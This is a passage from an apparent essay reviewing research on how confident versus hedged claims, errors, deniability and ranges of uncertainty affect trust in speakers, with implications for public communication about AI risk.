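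The example fits the collapse in the sure witness's ratings, but it also predicts a modest fall in the unsure witness's rating, which instead rose from 3.79 to 4.10 after his error. Participants may have rated him by comparison with the discredited sure witness, or they may have understood "not sure" to mean "quite possibly wrong". If reliable speakers' unsure claims came true only 30% of the time, a miss would raise the chance that the speaker was reliable to 58%. In either case, the rise is a poor guide to how people would rate a forecaster who said "70%" and was wrong, because that forecaster still claimed to be more likely right than wrong.

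Comparing confidence with accuracy also takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* tested adults and children aged five and six. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was sure both times, while the other was sure only when right. Both then made further claims confidently. Adults believed the witness who had been sure only when right, but children and adults who had to do another task at the same time believed the one who had been sure both times.

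Even attentive adults with good information have trouble using it. Zonca and colleagues gave 89 people seven artificial advisers, with 54 trials for each, and in the first experiment participants learned the right answer after every trial. They adjusted how much they relied on each adviser overall, but did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual pieces of advice. Telling participants about the advisers' accuracy and calibration in the second experiment did not fix this. People who half-follow a public argument about AI are probably more like the distracted adults than like someone weighing two witnesses side by side, so they may punish a confident error much less than the example implies.

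### Confidence as a pledge

Shared interests help keep confident speakers honest, but they do not explain why anyone should listen to a confident speaker whose interests differ from their own. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) suggests that reputation can also help keep speakers honest. In this account, a speaker who sounds confident risks punishment or a loss of reputation if the message turns out to be unreliable. Someone with weak evidence would be foolish to take that risk often, so listeners have a reason to accept what confident speakers tell them. An expression of confidence that works this way is a commitment signal.

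Someone who says "the key must be in the closet" has committed to more than someone who says "the key might be in the closet", and can expect more blame if it isn't there. A confident manner commits a speaker less than confident words do, and *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* found that people who conveyed confidence without words mostly escaped the penalty for being wrong.

Vullioud and colleagues drew three predictions from this account:

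- Confident messages persuade more.
- If listeners accept a message because the speaker sounded confident, and it turns out to be unreliable, the speaker pays a cost.
- That cost is larger than the cost to a speaker whose message listeners accepted for some other reason, such as the speaker's competence.

They regarded the first prediction as well established, the evidence for the second as supportive but ambiguous, and the third as untested. In the first three experiments, participants got the same advice from a confident speaker and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident speaker, but when the advice proved misguided, they came to trust the unconfident one more. The third and fourth experiments tested the last prediction by having participants choose between two speakers who differed in either confidence or competence. Participants followed the more confident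 or more competent speaker, but when the advice failed, the confident speaker lost more trust than the competent one.

That last result fits the idea of a pledge, because the competent speaker had not staked anything on sounding sure. But a listener who merely learns from errors could react the same way. Suppose the listener in the invented example has good reason to think a competent adviser is 90% likely to be reliable. If that adviser makes a "70% sure" claim and is wrong, the listener's estimate falls only to 84%, while the estimate for the confident stranger falls from 50% to 9%. The listener still has evidence of the adviser's competence after the mistake, but confidence was the only evidence in the stranger's favour, and the mistake has discredited it.

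University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* describes a related theory, published in *Psychological Review*, that overconfidence persists because it is a costly signal. On this account, only able people can withstand the failed businesses and poor decisions that overconfidence brings, just as only a healthy peacock can survive with a heavy, conspicuous tail. Overconfident speakers are therefore harmed by acting on their beliefs, whereas under the pledge account they are harmed only if listeners notice the error and remember who made it.

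### Confidence without evidence

The two accounts differ when a speaker has an excuse. Suppose Ben recommended the restaurant after ten excellent meals there, and Ava had a bad meal because the chef had left that morning. She learns almost nothing about Ben's judgement from it, so she should forgive him completely if she only wants to know whom to trust, but if she treats his certainty as a pledge, she may still blame him for breaking it.

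Pozzi and Mazzarella report that in the 2008 experiments by MacCoun and colleagues, the confident witness's credibility recovered fully once participants learned that his mistake was justified. In their own version, they told participants that the man both witnesses had wrongly identified had an identical twin who was a friend of the driver. The confident witness's rating went back up to 4.07, and 63% believed him, the same share as at the start.

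His rating was still a little below the original 4.38. Pozzi and Mazzarella take the gap as a sign that breaking a commitment counts against a speaker even when the speaker had good reason to make it. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.005, against a threshold of about 0.006) and the earlier experiment had found no such gap.

They also tested the reverse case, in which a speaker is sure and right but has no good reason to be sure. Another 109 participants read the same testimony and learned that both witnesses had identified the right man. They then learned from security camera footage that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face. The table gives the average credibility ratings in both experiments.

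| What participants knew | Sure witness, wrong with a good excuse | Unsure witness, wrong with a good excuse | Sure witness, right by luck | Unsure witness, right by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 4.38 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Also whether it was accurate | 2.67 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Also how good the evidence was | 4.07 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The lucky witness ended up with a lower rating than the one who was wrong about the twin. The share of participants who believed the lucky witness rose from 65% to 74% when he proved right, then fell to 49%. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that having good evidence for a confident claim matters more to a speaker's reputation than being right.

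Some of this drop may reflect suspicion of dishonesty, since a witness who confidently identifies a face he could not have seen seems to have made it up. People who make flat claims about AI usually draw strong conclusions from arguments and evidence that their critics can also examine. Listeners may see that as poor reasoning, which could reduce trust less than apparent lying. Pozzi and Mazzarella also note that a courtroom makes people especially aware of the need for accuracy and evidence, so the same speaker might lose less trust elsewhere.

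In both experiments, the unsure witness's rating hardly changed when participants learned about the evidence. When he was right, it rose only from 4.03 to 4.10, which could easily have been chance. As the pledge account predicts for a speaker who has staked little, hedging protected him from blame but also denied him credit.

These results matter for claims whose outcome is far off. Listeners could penalise the sure witness for an error only once they knew the outcome, but they can judge evidence at any time. A speaker who flatly predicts AI catastrophe can therefore lose trust years before anyone could know whether the prediction was true, if a critic persuades the audience that the evidence doesn't support certainty. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite 2016 research by Kominsky and colleagues that is consistent with this. People tended to believe the confident speaker when the answer was knowable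 and the cautious one when it was not.

### Holding back advice to keep credibility

If audiences punish confident errors, speakers who expect to need their audience again should avoid them. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, tested whether people in leadership positions do so. They put 690 participants in groups of five investors and one adviser. Each investor had 7 tokens to keep or invest. An investor who invested got back one token for each person investing, plus the investment's quality, a random whole number from 0 to 5. If all five invested, they lost tokens at quality 0 or 1, broke even at 2 and gained at 3 or more.

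Only the adviser had information about quality, a reading that was correct 80% of the time in most versions. The adviser could send only "Invest" or "Don't Invest". At any quality above 0, the adviser earned 10 tokens if all five invested and 2 if they didn't. So an adviser who saw a reading of 1 gained by recommending an investment that would cost the others money. The group played 20 rounds with the same adviser and saw the true quality after each.

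Of the 84 advisers in the four main versions, 12 consistently recommended investing whenever it would pay them, 44 consistently held back when the reading was low, and 28 followed no clear rule. Holding back made sense, because after an adviser recommended a bad investment, fewer investors followed the next two recommendations to invest. The effect had faded by the third.

Bad advice also made advisers less persuasive to people it had not harmed. After the 20 rounds, each adviser moved to a new group, which saw a summary of the adviser's record. When advisers who had never recommended a bad investment said "Invest", an average of 4.08 of the five investors did so. The average was 3.83 for advisers with one bad recommendation and 2.92 for those with two or more.

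Advisers could also be too cautious. Among groups that had got out of the habit of investing, advisers who recommended investing at a reading of 2 or more earned the most, ahead of both the boldest advisers and those who waited for a 3 or higher. Since advisers chose their own strategies, some of this difference may come from the kind of person who chose each one. In another version, a computer sent "Invest" at every reading above 0. Investors followed its advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers, and the bolder policy did not increase the adviser's earnings. But the investors knew that the adviser had no control over the messages, which may have made them less willing to follow the advice.

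Cooper and colleagues did not vary how sure the advisers sounded, so their experiment is evidence about failed advice in general. One version also bears on whether excuses help. After each round, investors saw what reading the adviser had received, so they could tell an honest mistake from a misleading recommendation. This did not measurably increase how often they followed advice. The excuse about the twin had restored most of the witness's credibility, but the investors had lost money, and each also had to guess what the other four would do.

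An adviser's influence came largely from investors' guesses about what the others would do. When Cooper and colleagues let the investors see the same reading as the adviser, so that the advice contained no new information, about four in five still invested when told to, the same as before. Each investor could infer from the recommendation what the others were likely to do. Cooper and colleagues call a leader's ability to create this expectation social credibility. Campaigns to restrict AI are similar, because one person's protest or donation achieves little unless many others join in. If an unqualified warning turns out to be wrong, a campaign could therefore lose support even among people who still accept its arguments, if they expect everyone else to stop listening.

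## When confident speakers lose trust after an error, and when they keep it

In the experiments on witnesses and advisers, speakers who were confident but wrong usually lost their audience's trust. In 2011, Tenney and Spellman found the same with job applicants. Participants at first preferred the overconfident applicants, but chose their rivals after learning that the overconfident applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though both were equally skilled.

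Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) got a different result. In three studies, they either measured overconfidence as it arose in groups or varied how confident people seemed through tone of voice and posture. Confident people gained status while nobody knew how good they were at the task. Even after others saw clear, objective results showing that the confidence was unjustified, they gave the overconfident people at least as much status as people who had judged themselves accurately.

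Tenney, Anderson, Moore and two others later addressed the conflict in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), which, together with earlier work by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, explains much of it. Listeners can hold an error against a speaker only if they know how things turned out and are sure the speaker claimed otherwise. They don't know how things turned out if they get no accuracy feedback, and a speaker with plausible deniability can dispute what the claim was.

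### When listeners learn who was right

In the weight-guessing task, Sah and colleagues gave each participant a single adviser, confident or cautious, who was either right about all five photographs or wrong about each by 20 to 40 pounds. In the first experiment, participants learned the person's true weight after each photograph. In the second, one group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been. Both groups then rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

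| Adviser | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, second experiment (free feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Cautious and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Sounding sure raised the rating of an adviser who was right by 0.33 points in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, where the gain could easily have been chance. It lowered the rating of an adviser who was wrong by about 0.6 points in both. If sounding sure changes ratings by these amounts, an adviser would need about a 65% chance of being right to benefit from it on average, using the first experiment's figures, or about 81% using the second's. These thresholds are rough, because few advisers outside a laboratory are right or wrong five times in a row.

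Advisers lost more credibility after a confident error than after a cautious one, but the researchers detected no extra loss of influence on participants' own estimates. When feedback was free, participants gave advisers who were right a weight of 0.84 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, compared with 0.54 and 0.53 for advisers who were wrong. The adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to these weights in either experiment, whether the adviser was right or wrong.

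Participants gave a weight of more than 0.5 to someone they had seen fail repeatedly, which is odd. Part of the reason may be that Sah and colleagues used absolute values, so a move away from the advice counted as persuasion. If participants moved away from confident advisers more often than from less confident ones, the measure would also have hidden a penalty for confidence.

### When nobody checks

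Another group in the second experiment never learned whether the adviser was right. These participants rated confident advisers as more credible than cautious ones (3.54 to 3.20) and gave their advice more weight (0.93 to 0.60). They adopted the confident adviser's estimate almost completely, although half of the confident advisers were wrong every time. Confidence added 0.33 to the adviser's weight, far more than the 0.12 that a confident peer gained from unsure participants in the animal-counting task. The effect may have been larger because participants believed that the adviser had seen a full-body photograph and so knew more than they did.

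Confident advisers also had more influence in the third group, where participants could get feedback on a photograph only by giving up a lottery ticket. About 44% of participants bought feedback at least once, and the group accepted 22% of all offers. Participants had some reason to decline, since they could win at most two tickets per photograph and the feedback came after their final estimate, so it could help only with the remaining photographs.

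Participants checked confident advisers less, though feedback cost everyone the same. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. On average, they bought it 0.63 times out of five for the confident adviser and 1.58 times for the cautious one. Yet confident advisers were more worth checking, because participants who never bought feedback gave them a weight of 0.83, against 0.42 for cautious advisers. Among participants who did buy it, the weights were nearly the same (0.67 and 0.68). Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

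This suggests that a confident manner can protect speakers by persuading listeners and by making them less likely to look for errors. The protection is weaker when other people do the checking, as when a newspaper tracks politicians' predictions and publishes the results.

Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose records are easy to look up. They are more pessimistic about political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too long-term to check.

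Listeners also need feedback that exposes the error. The students in Price and Stone's experiments saw how every stock had performed and still preferred the overconfident financial adviser. Sah and colleagues point out that both advisers called 18 of the 24 stocks correctly, and on each of those the overconfident adviser's probability was closer to what happened. A listener who judged the forecasts one at a time would have seen the overconfident adviser do better three times out of four. The students also made no forecasts of their own, so they may not have followed the advisers' forecasts closely. Such feedback is poor at exposing someone who says 80% when 65% would be more reasonable, but it easily exposes a flat claim that turns out to be false.

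### Advisers who are always wrong

Some speakers are repeatedly wrong without their listeners finding out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with AI advisers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

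The third of their four experiments was the hardest test for the adviser, because the adviser had to talk participants out of a right answer on the fifth question. That was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The 420 students either learned the correct answer after each conversation or never learned it. Half of them had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from an AI assistant stating the answer.

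| | Switched after four rounds of right advice | Switched after four rounds of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, nearly half of the students gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of when an adviser that had been wrong all four times urged them to. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it is safest to assume that the adviser's record made no difference. With feedback, the record made a large difference. Earlier experiments gave the same result with the questions participants were least sure about. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of them, and the always-right adviser 90%. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 61%, although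 participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. As in the weight-guessing experiments, people relied on an adviser more than their opinion of it would suggest.

Even the students without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, advisers who disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% of the time when arguing for a false one. But students who had resisted false answers were no warier of the same adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, an audience may reject a speaker's claim and still be just as open to the speaker's next one.

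In every experiment, participants were also ready to follow the AI from the first conversation, and they relied on it less only after evidence of errors. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a similar pattern with advisers of varying expertise. Participants began too optimistic about the advisers and, because of confirmation bias, did not fully correct their beliefs. The optimism disappeared when researchers gave them accurate expectations about each adviser at the start. Audiences should therefore benefit more from seeing a speaker's published record before they hear the speaker than after they have formed an opinion.

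Listeners can sometimes use their own knowledge to judge advisers without feedback. In a study from 2000 that Jones and colleagues discuss, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events and found that participants could tell good advisers from bad without learning the answers. Anyone who knows roughly when the US constitution was written has reason to doubt an adviser who dates it to 1450. Listeners can't judge claims about the effects of superintelligence this way, because nobody has that kind of knowledge about them.

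### Can AI advisers stand in for human speakers?

The experiment with human advisers gives some reason for doubt. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some with another participant and others with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Everyone receiving advice got feedback. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. An adviser's record made little, if any, difference when the adviser was human. Those advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a gap that could easily be chance.

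This may reflect the particular people who served as advisers more than human speakers in general. They had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned, often on subjects they knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might well have attributed it to luck. Human advisers also had less trust to lose, since in the first conversation they persuaded only 50% of the participants who disagreed with them, while the AI persuaded 83%. Someone who has written a book about AI risk chooses the position, knows the subject and may start with a high reputation, so they resemble the AI adviser in some respects.

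Participants always got feedback on the human advisers, so these results cannot show how a consistently wrong person would fare without it. The nearest evidence comes from Sah and colleagues, whose fictional human advisers also kept their influence when nobody could check them. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that listeners are bad at noticing an unreliable source unaided. The exact percentages are a poor guide to human speakers. Jones and colleagues also paid nothing for correct answers, used questions on which few people have strong feelings, and did not vary how sure the adviser sounded. Their work shows that feedback is needed to expose a bad adviser, but not how much worse a confident bad adviser fares than a cautious one.

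### When a speaker can deny the claim

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore gave their participants clear feedback, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why the overconfident people kept their status. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* instead points to how speakers expressed their confidence. The studies that found a penalty used speakers who put their confidence into words, while those that found none used speakers who showed it through voice and bearing. Unlike someone who said "I'm certain," a speaker who only looked certain can later deny having claimed to be, and listeners may partly believe the denial.

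In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online chose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photos of faces. Their chance of winning $50 would depend on both their own score and their partner's. Some participants read statements from two men who had done a practice round. One was confident that he had "performed better than the vast majority", and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The rest watched videos of the two men talking about where they came from and how many siblings they had. One sprawled in his seat, looked up at the interviewer and spoke in a confident voice, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants picked a partner, learned that both men had scored below average, and picked again.

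The researchers repeated the experiment with women as candidates, and then with students who read statements or met the candidates in person. The table also includes two later experiments, described below.

| Experiment | How the candidate or adviser showed confidence | Preferred the confident person before results | Preferred the confident person after results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (444 participants) | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
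| | Manner, on video | 69% | 67% |
| Women (311) | Written statement | 69% | 38% |
| | Manner, on video | 71% | 66% |
| In person (256) | Written statement | 60% | 37% |
| | Manner, face to face | 66% | 65% |
| Same videos, different task (536) | Manner, while doing the relevant task | 83% | 47% |
| | Manner, while doing an unrelated task | 77% | 63% |
| Advisers (302) | Confident speech plus written statement | 71% | 42% |
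| | Confident speech only | 83% | 45% |
| | Same videos without sound | 73% | 56% |

Before the results, participants in the first three experiments were about equally drawn to candidates who acted confident and candidates who stated their confidence in writing. Afterwards, most participants dropped the candidate who had made the written claim and stayed with the one who had only acted confident.

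The ratings behind these choices show that part of what looks like punishment for overconfidence was credit for a rival who had admitted weakness in words. In the experiment with men, the confident candidate ended up equally unpopular whether he had made a written claim (2.80 on a six-point scale) or shown a confident manner (2.82). His rival's rating stayed at 3.19 if he had written that he probably did badly, but fell from 3.07 to 2.45 if he had only looked timid. The women's ratings followed the same pattern. With the students, however, the confident candidate did lose more from words than from manner, falling to 3.50 after a written claim and to 4.33 after a face-to-face meeting.

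That experiment also differed in that both candidates turned out to be average, so the confident one had claimed too much and the cautious one too little. Students who had read the statements still preferred the cautious candidate by 63% to 37%. In the weight-guessing experiments, too, cautious advisers who turned out to be right lost little or nothing for sounding unsure. Audiences seem to forgive understatement more easily than overstatement.

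A further experiment, with about 460 people, tested whether candidates could believably deny their earlier confidence. After the poor results came out, both candidates said that they had expected them and had never been confident. On a six-point scale, participants rated the denial's believability at 3.63 when the candidate had only acted confident and 2.33 when he had made a written claim.

### When a confident manner loses its protection

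These results could also mean that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive confident people anything. To test this, the researchers showed all participants the same 20-second videos of two men answering questions on a tablet. One nodded and tapped the screen smoothly, while the other wavered. Some participants believed the men were doing the emotion-guessing task, so the men's confidence was clearly about their performance on it. Others believed the men were rating products online, so their confidence had nothing to do with their scores on the task.

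When the men seemed to be rating products, the confident one's share of the choices fell from 77% to 63% after the poor scores came out. When he seemed to be doing the task itself, his share fell from 83% to 47%. If participants had simply liked his manner, they should have forgiven him equally in both cases. However, the 47% share is too close to half to show that they had come to prefer the cautious man.

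In the last experiment, 302 students played managers judging two advisers. Each adviser appeared in a five-second clip announcing two business decisions. The first adviser was sure of both decisions, and the second was sure of one but hesitant about the other. Students then learned that each adviser had made one good decision and one disastrous one. Some students had heard the clips and also read how confident each adviser said he was, some had only heard them, and some had watched without sound, so they could see that an adviser was confident but not hear what he was confident about.

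When asked whom they would believe about a further decision, 68% of students who had read the statements chose the cautious adviser, as did 62% of those who had only heard the clips. Among those who had watched without sound, 57% chose the confident one, a majority small enough to be due to chance. These students still noticed that he had been too sure, rating him much surer of his decisions than his rival (4.91 to 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they did not penalize him for it.

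This experiment is the most relevant to public claims about AI, for two reasons. It measured whom people would believe next, which matters more to a campaigner than whom they like. And its confident adviser was too sure of particular judgements, like a speaker who presents an uncertain danger as certain, whereas the written claims in the earlier experiments were boasts about being better than other people. But the experiment was not preregistered, and the difference between the silent clips and the version with written statements only just reached significance (*p* = 0.050).

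The experiments do not test a speaker who delivers hedged words in a firm manner. This combination would interest anyone who wants to warn the public without claiming certainty, because in principle the speaker would benefit from the firm manner, and no single outcome could refute their claims.

Speakers can also create deniability with words. Roddel (2018), in *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability*, quotes Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, on two ways to do this. A speaker can make bold claims about the future, which nobody can disprove at the time, or later attack whoever reports the error, for example by calling the report fake news. The experiments tested neither, because participants always learned the results within minutes from a source they had no reason to doubt.

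Meikle also gives an example of wording that removes this protection. Ken Adelman predicted in the Washington Post in 2002 that defeating Saddam Hussein and liberating Iraq would be a "cakewalk". Nobody could refute the prediction that year, but "cakewalk" left no room for reinterpretation once people were dying. If Adelman had written that the war would be a success, he could have argued for years about what counted as success. A bold prediction is therefore safe from refutation only until the outcome is clear, unless its wording is vague enough to reinterpret.

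### Do advisers become more careful?

Punishing confident errors would be more useful if it taught speakers to be careful, and some speakers do learn. About half of the advisers in Cooper and colleagues' investment game consistently held back when the outlook was poor, at some cost to themselves in that round.

Experts may react in the opposite way. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* summarises six studies, whose subjects included chief financial officers predicting stock market returns and Major League Baseball umpires making calls. After learning that they had been wrong, experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions, and some responded with judgements that were too precise. This may help explain why professional economic forecasters remain so overconfident even though they learn every year how wrong they were.

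Markets for advice also reward overconfidence. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell advice to customers. The advisers were overconfident even when they had no competitors, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others. In such a market, an adviser who becomes more careful after a mistake risks losing customers to a rival who doesn't. In Hertz and colleagues' experiment, advisers also exaggerated their confidence when the client preferred a rival.

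Speakers on AI compete for attention too, and most are experts or present themselves as experts, so public embarrassment may do little to make them more cautious. If *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* is right about deniability, a speaker who has been proved wrong can also, instead of admitting doubt, take the easier option of sounding just as certain about claims that are harder to check.

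## The difference between an unsure adviser and uncertain advice

A speaker who makes a flat claim is hurt most if it turns out to be wrong, while one who sounds unsure is less persuasive from the start. A speaker can try to avoid both problems by stating confidently how uncertain the outcome is. For example, one weather forecaster might say, "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain," and another might say, "There is a 70% chance of rain." Both allow for a dry day, but the first is expressing doubt about his own judgement, while the second is estimating the chance of rain and may be quite sure of that estimate.

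Many experiments on confidence do not separate an unsure adviser from uncertain advice. The unsure witnesses in the imaginary trials doubted their own memories, and the cautious advisers in the weight-guessing task gave low confidence in their own estimates. Those results show how speakers lose influence by seeming unsure of themselves, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of confidently stating that the future is uncertain.

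### Which hedges cost the adviser

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested the distinction in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In some of the studies, people received advice based on betting-market data and predicted the results of that day's sports games. The advice was always good, and only its wording varied. Participants then rated how persuasive it was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wordings.

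| Wording | Ratings compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | The same or higher |
| "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win this game" | The same or higher |
| The two teams "will score between 197 and 217 points" | The same or higher |
| A confident prediction qualified by "probably" | Lower |

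When participants had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave certain advice. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers gain from expressing themselves confidently but not from "communicating false certainty".

The result for "probably" is odd, because a team that will probably win is also more likely to win. The two phrases may differ in effect because "more likely" compares the teams, while "probably" sounds like a speaker backing away from a prediction. A speaker therefore can't assume that every hedge about the world is safe, though a number seems safer than an adverb like "probably".

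These findings do not contradict Price and Stone's study, in which students preferred the financial adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. Both advisers gave probabilities, so the students were choosing between extreme and moderate numbers. People may accept a percentage as readily as a flat prediction and still prefer 90% to 65%.

Sport is also a setting that favours advisers who hedge. Fans know that the better baseball team often loses, so a flat prediction may strike them as naive. Similarly, Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people marked down forecasters who were highly confident about unpredictable events. Gaertig and Simmons also measured people's opinions of the advice and the adviser, which can differ from how closely people follow the advice.

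### Advice with a margin of error

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …?* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, measured whether people followed the advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a numerical prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half or more of them also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the right answer. For example, the model's best guess for a football game might be 45 total points, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The best guess was the same with or without the interval, and participants earned money for accurate final answers.

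In most of the studies, participants chose between submitting their own prediction and submitting the adviser's. In two, they could revise their own prediction, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice. The table shows five of the twelve studies.

| Prediction | Participants | Followed the best guess alone | Followed the best guess with an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
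| Hits in baseball games, advice from a model | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in baseball games, random advice from a person | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Other people's survey answers, advice from a person | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |
| US deaths from COVID-19 | 3,622 | weight of 0.48 | weight of 0.52 |

The interval raised advice-taking in 11 of the 12 studies, and the gain was statistically significant in seven. In the remaining study, advice-taking fell by about a point, which could easily have been chance. The gain averaged about three percentage points across the ten sports studies, which is small but runs against the idea that admitting uncertainty makes people less willing to follow advice. In the COVID-19 study, people who leaned towards Biden followed the models more than people who leaned towards Trump, but the interval raised advice-taking about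 equally in both groups.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why people may be more willing to follow advice that comes with an interval. People may not believe someone who claims to know exactly what will happen. They can also check their own guess against the interval, and may feel they should defer to the advice if their guess falls outside it.

An interval can also make bad advice more persuasive. In the study with random advice, participants predicted more accurately than the adviser, yet the interval made them more likely to abandon their own predictions. Another study compared good advice with random advice, and the interval had about the same effect on both. So people seem to treat an interval as a sign of competence, much as they do a confident tone, without being able to tell whether the adviser is competent.

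### Numbers and words in public statements

Scientists and statisticians often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

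*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each addition changed trust compared with giving the number alone.

| | Added a range | Added a statement that uncertainty exists |
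|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues (four experiments pooled) | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues (12 countries) | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues | about −0.04 | −0.09 |

In both studies, giving a range barely reduced trust in the source. The vague statement reduced trust more, especially trust in the number. Some of that loss is reasonable, because readers learn from "somewhat higher or lower" that the figure may be wrong but not by how much, while a range limits the possible error.

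Readers can also miss a mild hedge. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make readers think it was less certain, and had no effect on trust. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added that the true figure was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

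These experiments mainly concern facts about the present, which somebody could in principle measure exactly, whereas warnings about AI concern the future. Kerr and colleagues compared the two kinds of claim by giving 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a projection for the following week. Giving a range did not reduce trust in either number. Saying "there is some uncertainty" reduced trust in both numbers by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not reduce trust in the people who produced them.

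### When scientists gain trust by admitting uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in any of these experiments. Lauren Howe and colleagues did find a gain, which Howe describes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults about rising seas. Some people read that global warming would raise sea levels by about four feet. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. Those who saw both the best and the worst case trusted scientists more and thought the problem more serious. Giving only the worst case did not produce this gain.

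The gain also disappeared when the message added that storms would push seawater further inland and that scientists could not predict how much damage this would do. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits. The researchers suggested that scientists highlight the uncertainty they can bound and avoid overwhelming the public with factors they cannot quantify (Stanford News, 2019).

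That advice is awkward for anyone who wants to be candid about AI, because much of the uncertainty has no agreed limits. A speaker who followed it would present only the part of the problem that fits in a range. The audience might trust the speaker more, but it would know less about how uncertain the experts are.

Other research has found that ranges reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which Americans who saw a range for projected COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number. In another, people found someone describing an acne drug's side effects less credible if that person gave the risk as a range.

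The near-zero average effect may combine opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The average in any study would then depend partly on who took part. A speaker whose audience is already suspicious can't rely on the near-zero average.

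### Missing evidence and disagreement among experts

A margin of error is only one kind of uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, review research on health messages and distinguish three:

- Technical uncertainty is numerical, such as a margin of error. Its effects on credibility are usually neutral or positive.
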